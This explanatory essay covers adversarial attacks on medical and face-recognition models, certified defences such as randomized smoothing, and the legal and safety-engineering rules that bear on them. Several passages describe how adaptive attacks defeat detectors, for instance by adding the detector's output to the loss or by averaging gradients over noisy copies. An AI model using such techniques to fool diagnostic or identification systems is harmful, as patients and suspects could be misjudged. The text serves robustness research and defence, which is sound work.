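*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors meant to catch images altered to fool a model. The detectors relied on statistical traits that were by-products of particular attacks. Their designers had seen these traits in some altered images and assumed that all altered images must have them. An attacker who knows how a detector works can add its output to the loss, so that each gradient step makes the detector less likely to flag the image and the model more likely to give the wrong answer. Many of the detectors missed altered images even when the attacker knew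 nothing about the detector.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reported that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be incorrect. The usual advice was to test each defence against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, but this was often not enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, although the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. No single method would have defeated all thirteen. A vendor therefore can't establish that a defence works by running a standard set of attacks, and has to employ someone who will try hard to defeat it.

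*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) also gives a theoretical reason to doubt impressive detection results. It proves that anyone with a reliable detector for changes up to size ε could build a reliable classifier for changes up to half that size. If an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2, the defender searches all the images within ε/2 of the altered one until the detector accepts one, and uses the model's answer for that image. The search must succeed because the original image is within range and the detector accepts it. The answer must be correct because the accepted image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and a reliable detector would have rejected it if the model got it wrong.

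This classifier is impractical because the search would take far too long, but the proof is useful for checking other people's claims. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them would imply classifiers far more robust than any known. More likely, the designers had not tested their detectors against strong enough attacks.

The 2026 radiology study by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska makes the unusually strong claim that one of its detector's strengths is "the inability to craft an adaptive attack". The detector flags an image if added noise changes the model's score by more than a set amount. The paper's headline figure of 99.8% is for the best single combination of model, type of scan and attack. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones.

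The researchers tested the detector against four standard attacks, none designed to evade it. They left out attacks that failed to change the model's answer, which is defensible because a failed attack does no harm. A more serious limitation is that the multi-step attacks stopped as soon as the answer changed. This left the image barely past the model's decision threshold, where a little noise can easily push it back. An attacker who had read the paper would continue past that point and calculate each step from the average gradient over many noisy copies of the image, so that the wrong answer survived the noise.

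The model that adds up pixels shows that noise-resistant attacks can exist. The attack on it lowers the patient's total from 0.4 above the threshold to about 0.1 below. The detector's noise, at 3% per pixel, would typically move the total by 0.007 whether or not the image had been attacked, so the detector could not tell an attacked image from a clean one. Real networks are not simple sums, and noise evidently disrupts standard attacks on them, but that is not evidence that it would disrupt every attack.

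Tramèr's proof does not settle whether the detector can be defeated. If the detector's average results held against every attack that changes pixels by up to 1%, the proof would imply that a classifier could keep about 92% of its correct answers under changes of up to 0.5%. The model in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* keeps a similar share on everyday photographs, so the radiology result is not beyond what is known to be possible. Still, getting as much robustness from a little added noise as others get from computationally intensive retraining would be remarkable. The claim that nobody can defeat the detector is unsupported until someone has seriously tried.

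The detector could still be worth using against people who run standard attack software and don't know the detector exists. If 1 image in 1,000 were attacked, about 97% of its alerts would be false. Sending the 3% of cases it flags to a dermatologist would be a modest burden for a clinic where software discharges patients on its own. But if staff had to investigate each alert as a possible crime, they would soon stop doing so.

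### A guarantee from random noise

A mathematical guarantee would end this contest between defenders and attackers, at least for the changes it covers. The method that works best for large models is randomized smoothing. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and outputs the most common answer. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the original image smaller than a certain radius R can alter this answer:

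R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the typical size of the noise on each value in the image, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model gives its most common answer for a share p_A of the noisy copies and its second most common answer for a share p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

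The guarantee holds because most noisy copies of a slightly altered image could also have been made from the original. If the model gives the same answer on 99% of the noisy copies of the original, it must give that answer on at least 91% of the copies after a change of size 0.25, however the attacker chose the change. The guaranteed share falls to half only when the change reaches 0.58. The proof assumes nothing about how the model works, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

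The computer has to estimate the shares from a limited number of copies, so the 3/n rule applies again. If there are two possible answers and all of 1,000 copies get the same one, this shows with 95% confidence only that p_A is above 0.997, which gives a radius of 0.69. The same result with 10,000 copies would raise the radius only to 0.86. The assumption of random draws is safe even under attack, unlike in an ordinary test, because the defender's computer draws the noise and the attacker cannot choose it.

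The radius measures the length of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by 0.02, about as much as the one-step attack on Gabriel and Yusuf's chest model did, produces a change of length 0.02 × √150,528, or about 7.8. That is 13 times the guaranteed radius of 0.58. If an attacker changes every value equally, that radius covers changes of only 0.0015 per value, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

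More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, choosing the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a guarantee that extends at least to the stated radius.

| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
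|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so a high-resolution scan might allow a larger radius than these figures suggest. But a small or faint nodule could vanish in noise that leaves a photograph of a dog recognisable. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing with other kinds of noise, which can guarantee regions of other shapes. It also describes several negative results about the method's limits.

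### What a proof leaves out

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. For smoothing, the formal description of an attack is a change shorter than R. Suppose an attacker paints out a tumour that covers 20 by 20 pixels, changing each pixel's three colour values by 0.3. That change has length 0.3 × √1,200, or about 10. No useful guarantee could cover it, since a good model should change its answer once the tumour is gone. Smoothing also doesn't protect against someone who swaps two patients' scans or hides instructions for a language model in a referral letter.

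Smoothing also guarantees only that small changes to the image won't change the model's answer. If the model misses a cancer in the original image, smoothing can guarantee that the model will also miss the cancer after any small change.

Complete proofs are easier for the simple tools that courts and benefit agencies use. If each of the nine factors in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) had at most four possible values, there would be at most 262,144 combinations, and a computer could check within seconds that the software scores every one as the published rules require. No attacker could then find an input that the software scores contrary to the rules. But the check would not show that the defendant's record was genuine, or that the rules predict failure to appear.

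Even a perfect proof that Michigan's MiDAS software followed the agency's logic trees would not have prevented its false findings of fraud, because the trees treated honest mistakes as fraud.

### Testing many random changes

Average risk involves one unaltered image per patient, and adversarial risk involves the worst altered one. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 study of medical images, propose a measure between the two. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a model still gives the right answer after a random change within a set limit:

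Probabilistic robustness of x = P( f(x + δ) = y ), where δ is random and ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

Here γ is the limit, and the tester has to specify how the random changes arise. The bowel tissue classifier in the study, which did badly on blurred images, was also sensitive to brightness. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 63% when brightness changed in one direction and to 77% when it changed in the other. A larger network was more accurate on clean images but hardly better under motion blur, at 40.7% compared with 40.2%. A hospital that compared the two only on clean images would have missed this shared weakness.

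Zhang and colleagues argue that this measure is more relevant to real use than the worst case, because it allows for some harmful changes and estimates how likely they are. This is convincing for accidental errors, provided that the random changes resemble the faults of the hospital's own equipment. A model that passes a test with blur may still fail on a new scanner with a different fault.

High probabilistic robustness does not protect against an attacker who can choose the change. In the example of the model that adds up pixels, probabilistic robustness against small random noise is almost exactly 100%, but robust accuracy for the same patient, with changes of the same size, is zero. Smoothing turns a high success rate under random noise into a guarantee against chosen changes, but only for a model that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, and only for changes within a small radius.

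Probabilistic robustness measures how likely an attacker is to succeed by guessing, without knowing the model's parameters or seeing its scores. If 99.9% of random changes to an image are harmless, one attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Limiting how often anyone can resubmit an image therefore gives a clinic some protection from this attacker, but none from one who can use the gradient of a copy of the model to design the change and submit a single image.

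## What regulators, courts and safety engineers require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is one of the few laws to mention adversarial examples by name. Article 15 requires every "high-risk" AI system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Developers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to accidental errors and faults, for instance by having a backup.

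Another paragraph of the article requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with ready-made model components, and inputs designed to make the model err. Faint changes to a scan fit the last description, and prompt injection seems to fit it equally well.

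Article 15 sets no numerical levels, which is reasonable because the right level depends on the use. An X-ray model with a robust accuracy of zero against an attacker with full access could still be acceptable in a hospital where nobody can tamper with the images. But a developer could run a weak test and call it appropriate. European standards bodies are meant to supply the details, and their slow progress was one of the reasons the EU gave for postponing the rules.

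The Act also requires developers to document accuracy for the specific groups they intend the system to be used on, and to check their data for bias. It sets no maximum gap in accuracy between groups. If the Act applied in Britain, the supplier of the old police face search would have met the reporting duty by disclosing how much more often searches for black women returned innocent people. It would be debatable whether the supplier had done enough to narrow that gap.

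The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties by 16 months for uses that the Act lists individually and by a year for AI in products that already need safety approval.

| Use | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Police face search, in live or recorded footage | 2 December 2027 |
| Police tools that assess how reliable evidence is, or whether someone will offend | 2 December 2027 |
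| Software that helps judges establish facts or apply the law | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that assesses who is entitled to public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software that needs outside review as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

Software that reads scans for cancer normally belongs in the last row. Systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt from the duties until someone significantly changes their design.

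The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Article 15 would probably not apply to a European copy of MiDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection system. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, whatever the technology, but it does not require anyone to test the software against attacks.

Under the Act, two competent people must separately confirm a face-search match before anyone acts on it, although national law can waive this for the police where it would be disproportionate. Police also may not make a decision that harms someone legally based only on a search of recorded footage. The second rule is probably more useful, because it makes officers look for evidence beyond the resemblance.

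### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles attacks separately from ordinary errors. It finalized its guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices in September 2023 and has since revised it. Under the guidance, manufacturers should assess how easily someone could exploit each weakness, rather than estimate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents, as they would for a part that wears out. They should submit a threat model, a list of the software's components, and the results of security tests, including attempts to break in. Since 2023, a statute has required manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to provide, among other things, the component list and a plan for dealing with newly discovered weaknesses.

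The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled device software is more specific about models, but the agency issued it as a draft in January 2025. It lists data poisoning and model evasion, its term for inputs crafted to cause a wrong answer, among the threats manufacturers should consider. It also recommends reporting performance separately by sex, age, race, hospital and type of scanner. A third document, which became final in December 2024, lets manufacturers agree in advance with the FDA on how they will retrain a model after it goes on sale.

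None of the three sets a minimum robust accuracy. Even final guidance does not bind manufacturers, though regulators are likely to question a company that ignores it.

Manufacturers' freedom to choose which attacks to test against matters more than the lack of a figure. Even researchers often fail to find the weaknesses in their own defences, and a manufacturer has less reason to try hard. Reviewers would learn more from a test by an outside team that had the model's parameters, several weeks and a reward for success.

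### A face match as grounds for arrest

American police need probable cause to arrest someone or search a home. Courts describe probable cause as a "fair probability" and have declined to put a number on it, so no court has had to say what false positive identification rate would be low enough. Courts have instead asked what other evidence the police had and what they told the judge who signed the warrant.

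In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech. The case concerned the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio over a bad cheque. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, had claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. Meredith denied him immunity at this stage, and saw good reason to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he came to suspect Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

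The ruling lets Osorio's suit continue but does not decide it. A judge generally assumes this early in a case that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Kilmer may still produce other evidence that he relied on.

Porcha Woodruff's suit over her arrest for a carjacking in Detroit got further but failed. In *Woodruff v. Oliver*, Judge Judith Levy granted the officer summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial after both sides have gathered their evidence. Associated Press' *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* reports that Levy found the arrest troubling, but Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The victim had picked Woodruff from a photo line-up after the face search, and the officer did not immediately know of anything ruling her out as an accomplice. Her lawyer planned to appeal.

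Levy was aware of the technology's weaknesses. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supports the defendant in an Ohio murder case, quotes a passage that says today's face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable".

The two decisions are legally compatible, because a face match alone is not enough but a match supported by a witness can be. The distinction is much weaker as reasoning about evidence, since a witness's choice from a line-up built around a face match adds very little. Meredith's word "uncorroborated" leaves open whether such a choice would count as corroboration, which may be the most important issue in the ruling for innocent suspects in future cases.

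Detroit's police have gone further than Levy required. They no longer arrest people based on face search results alone or on a photo line-up that came from a face search, according to the Associated Press. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

### What the police tell the judge

The Ohio case, *State v. Tolbert*, is about candour. In February 2024 a street camera in Cleveland recorded a man shooting Blake Story, but the killer's face was not clear enough to search. Six days later, detectives watching live cameras nearby saw a man with a similar build, walk, hairstyle and clothes go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a regional intelligence centre, which ran them through Clearview AI, a search engine for faces. It returned eight photographs, including two of Qeyeon Tolbert.

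The detective wrote in the warrant application that police had "received an identification" through the centre, but did not mention face recognition, the photographs of other people, or the warning on the results that they were only leads. Police searched Tolbert's home, found a pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit, and charged him with murder.

Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that the trial judge, Richard McMonagle, excluded the evidence from the search in January 2025. He compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough for probable cause by itself. The state appealed and won. Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, wrote for the appeals court that McMonagle had not made the findings the law requires. The court sent the case back without deciding whether police can rely on a face search.

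Those findings follow a test from the US Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Franks v. Delaware*. A judge first asks whether the officer made a false statement on purpose or with reckless disregard for the truth. A misleading omission can count as a false statement. The judge then strikes out the false parts and asks whether the rest would still justify the warrant. Ohio's courts also ask whether the officer presented an inference as a fact. The more complex the reasoning behind an inference, the more important it is that the judge issuing the warrant can examine it.

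In January 2026 the trial court applied the test and excluded the evidence again, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. The court found that the application contained deliberately false or reckless statements, and that the rest of it was not enough to justify a warrant. The state appealed within three days.

The second step is open to dispute. The detectives had seen the suspect leave and re-enter the building before they applied for the warrant, and they did not need face recognition for that. His resemblance to the killer in build, clothes and walk linked him to the murder. Tolbert's lawyers replied that on the night of the shooting, the cameras had shown the man going in and out of a different building.

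The face search did not help settle this, because the software never compared Tolbert with the killer. Even a perfect match would have shown only who walked to the shop. A complete application would have exposed this gap, but a rule requiring police to use accurate software would not have. None of the rulings decides whether Tolbert is guilty, and if he is, excluding the pistol could help a murderer go free.

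The centre's email had called Tolbert only a "likely match", and in its brief the ACLU compares the application to one that presents a hesitant witness as certain. In a Pennsylvania case, the court found it misleading for an officer to write that a witness "recognized" a suspect when the witness had said the suspect looked "an awful lot like" the culprit. The ACLU also states that Clearview's database holds more than 70 billion images. If one pair of strangers in a billion scored above the threshold, a search for someone not in the database would return about 70 images of innocent people.

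Courts can apply such tests only when they know about a search. The brief cites a *Washington Post* investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, which found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the searches. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled in *State v. Arteaga* that a defendant was entitled to details of the software and its error rates. Of these American rulings, this one comes closest to requiring a measured accuracy.

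Disclosing the use of AI can also be enough to make a case fail. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, reports that an Arizona judge found no probable cause and released a drink-driving suspect after reading that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to write the report. The AI had not identified anyone, but a judge who relies on a report needs to know that the officer saw what it describes.

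Requirements about demographic groups come mostly from outside the law on arrests. Under a model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, police may use only algorithms that NIST has evaluated, and must set a minimum accuracy for face matches in all demographic groups. Each force chooses the percentage. Whether software met the minimum would depend on which searches the force counted. At a threshold of 0.80, Britain's old software might well have passed a 95% standard that counted only searches for people in the database, but it would have failed one that counted searches for black women who were not in it, since nearly a tenth of those returned an innocent person.

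The same issue has arisen in English law under equality legislation. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully, partly because it had never tried to find out whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased.

### Computer evidence at trial

A proposed addition to the US Federal Rules of Evidence, Rule 707, would apply the requirements for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence presented without an expert in federal trials. Under the existing Rule 702, an expert witness must base an opinion on sufficient data and reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. A lawyer can avoid that scrutiny by presenting a program's output without an expert. Rule 707 would close this gap, except for the output of simple scientific instruments.

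The judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal also has to pass the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress, so it could not take effect before December 2027.

Under the committee's draft note, judges would consider whether the training data represented the people involved in the case and whether anyone had validated the program in similar circumstances. Together with the known error rate, which judges already consider for expert methods, these criteria cover average accuracy and performance by group, but they cover attacks much less. The committee also drafted a deepfake rule that would require a party offering a suspicious recording to do more to prove it genuine, but held the rule back.

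Rule 707 would not have helped anyone arrested after a false face match, because police use the match to find a suspect and prosecutors then present other evidence. In Tolbert's case, the defence asked for a hearing on whether face recognition was reliable enough for a trial, but the state said it did not intend to use the match as evidence, so no hearing took place.

English courts presume that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence that it does not. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it was often a burden with no benefit, and courts went back to the earlier presumption.

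Post Office branches used an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster who ran the branch of theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted most of these cases. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. In 2024 Parliament quashed the convictions by statute.

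The presumption left subpostmasters to show that a bug had caused an unexplained shortfall, which they could hardly do without access to Fujitsu's error logs. The system also worked nearly all the time. Suppose 12,000 branches each close their accounts 12 times a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 1,000. The accounts are 99.9% reliable, but there are still 144 false shortfalls a year. Prosecutors see only the branches with shortfalls, so they need to know how many of those shortfalls result from theft, and they cannot work that out from the 99.9% figure alone.

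In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on how to change the presumption that computers work correctly, which stayed in force during the review. One difficulty is deciding which computer records should require proof of reliability. Few people want prosecutors to call an expert every time they produce a text message, but records from the Post Office's Horizon system would have looked routine too. A workable compromise would let a defendant who raises a specific doubt see the error logs, known bugs and access records, and then require the prosecution to prove the system was reliable.

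### Building a safety case

Safety engineers presume that a system is not safe enough until someone has made a convincing case that it is. This safety case begins with a claim about a stated use, such as "this program is acceptably safe for advising doctors in this intensive care unit". The engineers divide the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. A reader can then see which evidence the claim depends on and challenge the weakest part.

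England's health service requires manufacturers of health software and the organisations that install it to produce safety cases. British police have no equivalent requirement.

In 2021 Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a six-stage method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine learning model. The last column of the table shows how each stage could include a claim about attacks, using the example of a program that recommends treatment for sepsis.

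| Stage | What the developers have to show | What attacks add |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How the model's errors could harm patients | Who could alter a blood pressure reading before it reaches the model |
| Requirements | What the model must do, in measurable terms | How far a limited change to the inputs may shift the recommended dose |
| Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Where each dataset came from and who could have edited it |
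| Training | That the choice of model suits the requirements | How ordinary and adversarially trained versions compare |
| Verification | That the model meets the requirements on new data | Results of adaptive attacks by an independent team, or a proof for limited changes |
| Deployment | That it still meets them once installed | Checks on the source of each reading, and alarms when readings conflict |

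In 2022 Paul Festor and colleagues worked through such a case for the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Too much or too little of either can kill these patients. The researchers defined four hazardous scenarios with the help of clinical experts. They then used old intensive care records to count how often the program would have recommended a hazardous dose and how often doctors had given one.

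The program did so less often than the doctors in three of the scenarios, and in the fourth the difference was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty for hazardous recommendations, which made it safer with no apparent loss of performance.

This is better evidence for a safety claim than an average error rate, because it concerns the errors most likely to kill. It has limits, which the researchers partly acknowledge. Doctors may have had reasons for a risky dose that the records leave out, and no patient received the program's treatment. The evidence also covers only the hazards that the experts thought of.

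The study used ordinary records, so it supports no claim about attacks, but the program's design would make one such claim easy to prove. The original 2018 version sorted patients into 750 groups and chose among 25 combinations of doses. Doctors could read all 750 recommendations in a few days. If none was dangerous for its group, no attacker could make the program produce a dangerous one by altering its inputs.

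That would still not protect a patient if someone changed their recorded blood pressure from dangerously low to normal. The program would put the patient in the wrong group and recommend a dose that was safe for that group. The safety case therefore needs evidence about the link between the monitor and the program, or about whether nurses would notice the discrepancy.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because its writers assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record must be safe. A hospital could make the same assumption about a model it has used for years without incident. One remedy is to pay somebody else to argue that the system is unsafe, and to require the developers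 to answer in writing.

### Controls outside the model

Much of the strongest evidence that a system is protected against attacks would concern things other than the model, such as network security, because a more robust model is little help against someone who can replace a whole scan. In a 2019 study, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues tested a hospital's security with its permission. They attached a small device to a CT scanner's network connection in about 30 seconds and could then intercept the scans, because the hospital did not encrypt them on its internal network.

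Digital signatures would protect better against tampering. The scanner computes a short code from all the pixels and the patient's details, and encrypts it with a secret key that never leaves the machine. Any computer with the matching public key can check that the code fits the image. The check fails if someone changes even one pixel or puts another patient's name on the scan, so it detects faint noise as reliably as a painted-out tumour. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supports signatures.

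Signatures have their own weaknesses. The scanner will sign whatever it records, including a misleading patch on a camera lens. Someone who takes over the scanner can sign false images. Legitimate compression breaks the signature unless the compression software signs the file again. Because many checks will fail for innocent reasons, the hospital has to decide in advance whether to have a person read a scan that fails or to repeat it.

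Police can rarely use the same control, because their footage comes from doorbells, shops and strangers' phones. They can compute a code for a clip when they receive it, which will reveal any later change but not an earlier forgery. Independent corroboration is more useful to them, and it also protects against accidental errors.

Corroborating evidence is more valuable the less often it would fit an innocent lookalike. In the earlier example, 40 of 1,000 leads are right and 960 are wrong. Suppose that phone records place 90% of guilty suspects near the crime, but only 1% of innocent ones, because most of them live far away. If police pursue only the suspects who were nearby, they keep 36 guilty people and about 10 innocent ones, so each remaining suspect is 79% likely to be guilty. If the search covers only local people, and half of the innocent ones were nearby anyway, the same check leaves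 36 guilty suspects and 480 innocent ones, and the likelihood of guilt is only 7%. A rule that requires "corroboration" without considering how often the evidence would fit innocent people will sometimes let through a suspect who is very likely innocent.

If police must corroborate a face recognition match, they will have to release some burglars who left no evidence except their face on a camera. American courts have accepted DNA database matches without other evidence, but DNA laboratories can estimate how often a stranger would match by chance. No police force can yet do that for a face taken from a doorbell camera.

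Doctors routinely corroborate positive results. A surgeon, for example, will normally want a biopsy before removing a breast. Few doctors order a biopsy for a patient whom the software has cleared, so a second test is unlikely to catch a cancer missed because of an attack or an accidental error. For those patients, the hospital has to rely on signed images and on sending some cleared cases to a doctor who has not seen the software's answer.
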